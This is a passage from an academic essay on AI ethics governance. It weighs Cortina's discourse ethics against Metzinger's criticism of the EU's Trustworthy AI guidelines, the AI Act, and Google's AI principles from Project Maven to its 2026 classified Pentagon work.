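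Cortina also admits that Europe does not act as it speaks and is far from respecting its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, but she does not conclude that the declarations are cosmetic. She argues that if Europe becomes irrelevant, nobody in the world will speak for a social market economy that protects social rights as well as civil ones. The EU therefore has a moral obligation to promote AI. This argument is risky because any government that wants to relax a rule can say that Europe has to catch up first. Cortina tries to limit it by insisting that Europe should never accept the loss of people's rights and privacy.

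### Metzinger's complaint

Metzinger gave his reasons in a newspaper article, parts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argues that robust AI would only help a dishonest company deceive more effectively. He infers that the talk of trust is really about developing markets, and that debates on ethics serve as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. He also finds the text deliberately vague and says that its authors used rhetoric to cover up the difficulty of explainability. This is a serious criticism of the principle that Cortina illustrates with Wysocki.

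His account of how the group worked is more damaging. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Companies and their lobby associations had 26 of the group's 52 seats, and four members were experts in ethics.

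The group also removed a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control, and left only a footnote. The pressure for this deletion came from the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi rather than from industry. Both had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed.

According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger also told a conference of European universities that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. The work on ethics therefore delayed the work on law, whether or not anyone had planned it.

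Even so, Metzinger called the Guidelines the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him as saying that the first selection of principles was "at least acceptable" but that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. Haggstrom had worked with him on passages the group did not use, and shared his disappointment.

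By 2021 Metzinger was also defending the commercial case for trustworthy AI. In the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race and that trustworthy AI could become its unique selling point. Cortina says much the same. Metzinger objects instead to the large companies, which in his experience treat ethical standards as marketing and threaten to leave Europe when anyone proposes to regulate them.

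### How Cortina could answer

Cortina does not address Metzinger's criticism in chapter 4, so a reply has to be drawn from her other views. She would surely agree that machines can't be trustworthy in the way people are. "Trustworthy AI" could be shorthand for AI whose makers and users deserve trust. But she objects to the phrase "autonomous car" and does not object to "trustworthy AI", though it has the same defect of directing attention to the machine instead of the people responsible.

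She has a better answer on motives. Discourse ethics judges a norm by whether those affected could accept it, whatever its proposers hoped to gain. A company that supports explicability only to look good has still supported a norm that someone like Wysocki could use against it.

This defends the principles that survived, but not the removal of the red lines, where Cortina's own theory supports Metzinger. A group in which half the members represent industry and four are ethicists is a poor approximation of a dialogue among all those affected. Lobbying to remove every non-negotiable limit looks much more like strategic than communicative reason. Cortina mentions that the group discussed two drafts with experts, but does not ask whose interests its members represented.

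She does distrust the companies. In an interview with Pascual (2024) for El País, she said that nothing guarantees the good use of AI if large companies seeking economic power control it. She did not say in that interview that companies write AI codes for their image. In *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, another address to the academy, Cortina (2026) observes that the big technology companies take care to keep the public interested by announcing astonishing innovations. She wants the people affected by the technology, rather than a few powerful firms, to decide where it goes. Her old charge of cosmetics would also fit the companies' AI codes, but that is an inference from what she wrote about business.

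### What the law changed

Her strongest reply to Metzinger is that binding law followed the Guidelines. Cortina says the AI Act extends the concern behind them, with similar principles and, for the first time, penalties. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, not on 14 March 2024 as she writes. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

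The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans systems with unacceptable risk and requires developers to meet strict obligations before they sell high-risk ones. Systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency requirements, and most other systems, such as video games, are subject to hardly any requirements.

The draft law included three of Metzinger's four red lines in some form. Cortina's example of an unacceptable risk is social scoring by governments. She lists remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition, as high-risk, and people who use a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. The draft left out autonomous weapons, and Metzinger complained in 2021 that it dismissed them in one sentence. He suspected that the arms lobby had influenced this.

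If companies used the debate on ethics to prevent regulation, they failed, though they may have delayed it, since two years passed between the Guidelines and the Commission's proposal. It is also uncertain whether the Guidelines deserve credit for the regulation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background in April 2020, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the Commission had largely ignored the group's proposals in its plans for legislation. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They did welcome the plan to assess AI systems before they reach the market, a requirement that later became part of the Act.

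A law also eases the problem of competitors, because every company that sells in Europe has to bear the cost of complying with the Act, whereas only the companies that follow voluntary guidelines bear the cost of those. The competitive pressure then falls on lawmakers instead. Under the Act, AI that employers use to evaluate or dismiss staff counts as high-risk, and Article 86 gives workers a right to an explanation of its role in such a decision. A European worker in Wysocki's position could use that right. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

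Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 92, 93 and 101 allow it to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If a model caused harm during a laboratory test, its developer could argue that the exemption applied. If that argument succeeded, the public would have to rely on other laws and on the company's own commitments.

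## A company's code: Google's AI principles since 2018

In June 2018 Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. It deleted the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. This long public record makes the code a good case for testing how useful Cortina's distinction between ethics and cosmetics is. Cortina does not seem to have written about the code, so applying her ideas to it goes beyond what she has said.

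### From Project Maven to classified networks

Google's code began with an employee protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026) notes that this analysis formed part of the targeting process. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the company's part in the project. TechSpot counts more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens of resignations. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles days later.

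Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It then named four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them
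- surveillance that breaks international norms
- anything meant for a purpose that goes against international law or human rights.

The first of these had an exception, since Google would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract.

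In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. They included the head of a drone company; Luciano Floridi, who also sat on the European expert group; and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew. The company dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

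In February 2025 Google replaced the objectives and the list with three tenets: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, gives as reasons that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had published common principles, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win this competition, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google still promised to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. It did not mention in the post that it had dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

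Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the post. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the revision, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

Google then moved into classified work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, a rival of Google, a supply-chain risk after clashing with Anthropic over military uses of its models. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had asked Pichai to turn down classified military work. Google signed a deal anyway, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists it among eight companies that the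 Pentagon named on 1 May.

The contract permits use of the models for any lawful government purpose. It adds that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the words "should not" are not binding.

Others left besides Turner. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a director had resigned by June. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

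### The code against the four tests

Those affected have had very little say. Employees changed the company's course in 2018, but they had to use a petition and resignations because Google had given them no formal role. People who live under the drones had no role at all. The 2019 council would have included outsiders, but Google chose all of them.

Google's current AGI Futures Council, which advises on the long-term risks of general AI, consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). García-Marzá would exclude board members from an ethics committee. Turner drafted a framework for military contracts that included a seven-seat review body, and he reserved two of the seats for the division that sells cloud services. By his account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework,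 and they never gave him an answer.

A proper dialogue would not necessarily have ended in a ban. Those affected by military AI include soldiers, civilians whom better intelligence might save, and people whom the AI might wrongly mark as targets. Discourse ethics requires Google to find out what they could all accept, but does not prescribe the outcome.

There is better evidence that the code shaped decisions. Maven doesn't count, because Google dropped it before the code existed. The $10 billion contract probably counts, at least in part, since Google cited the principles when it withdrew. Turner, who has no reason to flatter his former employer, also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. So the review process can still stop a project without the old list. Google also says that experts guided by the principles review its AI launches,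 but that doesn't show how many launches the reviews changed.

It is harder to judge whether Google follows its code when doing so costs money. In 2018 it gave up a chance at a very large contract, although it might not have won. By 2026 a refusal could have lost it much more than one contract, as the treatment of Anthropic had shown. But Google had removed the relevant pledges more than a year earlier, so its conduct in 2026 could not show whether it would have kept them.

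A company may have a good moral reason to change its mind, even if the reason is also convenient. If authoritarian governments are going to use AI in war, refusing to help democracies defend themselves could be wrong. Turner accepts that premise for the sake of argument but replies that Google could still have specified which military uses it would supply AI for.

He also argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. On this view, a company that promises to weigh benefits against harms each time has not adopted a principle. Hassabis can consistently say that his values are the same, because someone can give up pacifism and still value peace. But Turner reports that Hassabis also said the principles hadn't changed, and comparing the two versions shows that they have.

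Outsiders can verify less than they could under the 2018 list. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai did not specify at the time how Google would be held accountable for keeping its word. Still, anyone who learned of a weapons contract could point to the line it broke. Now the company weighs benefits and risks, and nobody outside it can tell whether it has done so correctly.

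Google lets outsiders test its models, and the 2026 report names the UK AI Security Institute and several independent evaluators who examined Gemini 3. García-Marzá's auditors would also have to examine contracts and complaints, which classified work makes nearly impossible. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seems unable to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI and seems to know little about that use. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, includes his remarks. If he is right, even Google could not carry out such an audit of itself.

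By these tests, the 2018 code was more than cosmetics, because it seems to have changed at least one expensive decision. The 2025 version is much closer to cosmetics. This comparison doesn't depend on knowing what Pichai or Hassabis privately wanted.

### Did the code make Google's power look legitimate?

A code's effectiveness does not determine whether it is ideology. A code that stopped a few weapons projects could still persuade the public that nobody else needs to supervise the company.

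Google uses its principles to reassure people. 王 reports that when the BBC asked about the resignations in October 2026, a spokesperson answered that the company reviews its public-sector contracts for compliance with its AI principles. Someone who remembered only the 2018 version would wrongly conclude that Google still refuses to work on weapons, and that mistake would suit Google. But ideology in Cortina's sense also has to make power look legitimate, and we can't tell from the spokesperson's answer whether it persuaded anyone.

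Researchers could test the charge of ideology by showing the principles to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how far they trust Google with military contracts and whether the law should restrict it. Lobbying records would also help if they showed Google citing its code as a reason not to legislate, or lawmakers accepting that argument. Without such evidence, the charge remains a plausible suspicion, much like Cortina's suspicion of the companies that fund transhumanism.

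However, the code and the protest behind it also gave critics inside the company a standard to hold it to. The staff letter of April 2026, quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), cites "our own history" as proof that Google's leaders can make the right choices. Liguori told the BBC that she had lost confidence in the company's loyalty to its declared values. These employees believed in the values enough to protest when they thought Google had abandoned those values, so the code made Google's power look less legitimate to them. But the public knows far less about the company than its employees do, and may have found the code more reassuring.

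### Do codes change what people do?

In 2018, the year Google published its code, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill reported an experiment in the paper *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a large professional society for computer scientists. The researchers gave 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code and compared their answers with those of a control group. They found no observable effect from the ACM's code.

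The result is discouraging, but participants saw a general code only once and answered questions about imaginary cases, with no job at risk and no review committee to face. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño came closer to real working conditions in 2010, when they pooled three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that having a code made no detectable difference after accounting for other influences, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. Companies that enforce their codes may also be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not fully explain the association.

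For a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Many had concerns, including about military uses, but the study suggests that insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited their ability to act on these. Liguori similarly said that people at Google feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

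This research fits Google's history reasonably well. The company withdrew from Maven because thousands of people protested together, though they had no code to cite. Eight years later, more than 600 signed the letter against classified work, and Google signed the contract anyway. A code seems to have the most effect when someone with power over a decision has to follow it.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

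Some writers conclude that voluntary responsibility is too weak to protect people's rights from AI. López González (2024), in *La inocencia de la responsabilidad social corporativa para proteger los derechos humanos*, calls corporate social responsibility laudable but ineffective. His main case is Facebook, now Meta, and its sale of users' data without their knowledge. He estimates that if Meta's shares had risen as Amazon's and Netflix's had over ten years, each would have been worth about $460 at the end of 2023 instead of $354, and he attributes the gap to Meta's poor ethics. Three share prices are weak evidence for that claim. By his own figures, Meta's price nearly tripled in 2023 alone, and he doesn't suggest that its ethics improved that year.

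López González expects investors, customers and employees to abandon companies they cannot trust, and does not call for legislation instead. Google's history is awkward for this view because its customer, the Pentagon, wanted fewer scruples. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in 2026 because it had walked away from a military contract in 2018. Keeping an ethical commitment had made the company look unreliable to them. This supports those who, like Ruiz Muñoz, want legislation to bind companies.

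The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that such criticism can go too far. Critics of ethics washing sometimes treat ethics as only a defence of self-regulation and dismiss moral philosophy along with the codes. Bietti calls this ethics bashing. She thinks the companies and these critics both mistakenly see ethics only as an instrument. She defends it as a way of reasoning that people can use to judge both corporate codes and proposed laws.

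Google's 2026 contract, which allows any lawful purpose, illustrates her point. A critic who cares only about legality can hardly object to it. Turner points out that some mass surveillance with AI is legal because legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind. Even the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Anyone who wants stricter laws has to explain, in moral terms, what is wrong with conduct that the present laws allow.

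Cortina is closer to Bietti than to the writers who would leave the matter to law or the market. She attacks cosmetic ethics because she takes ethics seriously. For her, ethics is how people make and justify decisions, so a bad code does not discredit it. She does not offer voluntary codes as a substitute for law. Cortina and Conill assign the protection of human rights to political power and ask civil society, including companies, to take its share of responsibility. Cortina also welcomed the AI Act and its penalties. Morandín-Ahuerma (2023) takes a similar position in *Menos, es más*, asking the industry to write and respect its own rules until binding ones exist, but warning that principles become dangerous if they are only a "lavado de cara" (face-wash).

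But Bietti's criticism also applies to Cortina when she recommends ethics because it makes companies profitable or Europe competitive. She then presents ethics as an instrument, even if she never thinks it is only that. Google defended its 2025 revision similarly, by linking democratic values to leadership in a global competition. Cortina could reply that in her view justice limits competition, and that Google removed a limit in order to compete.
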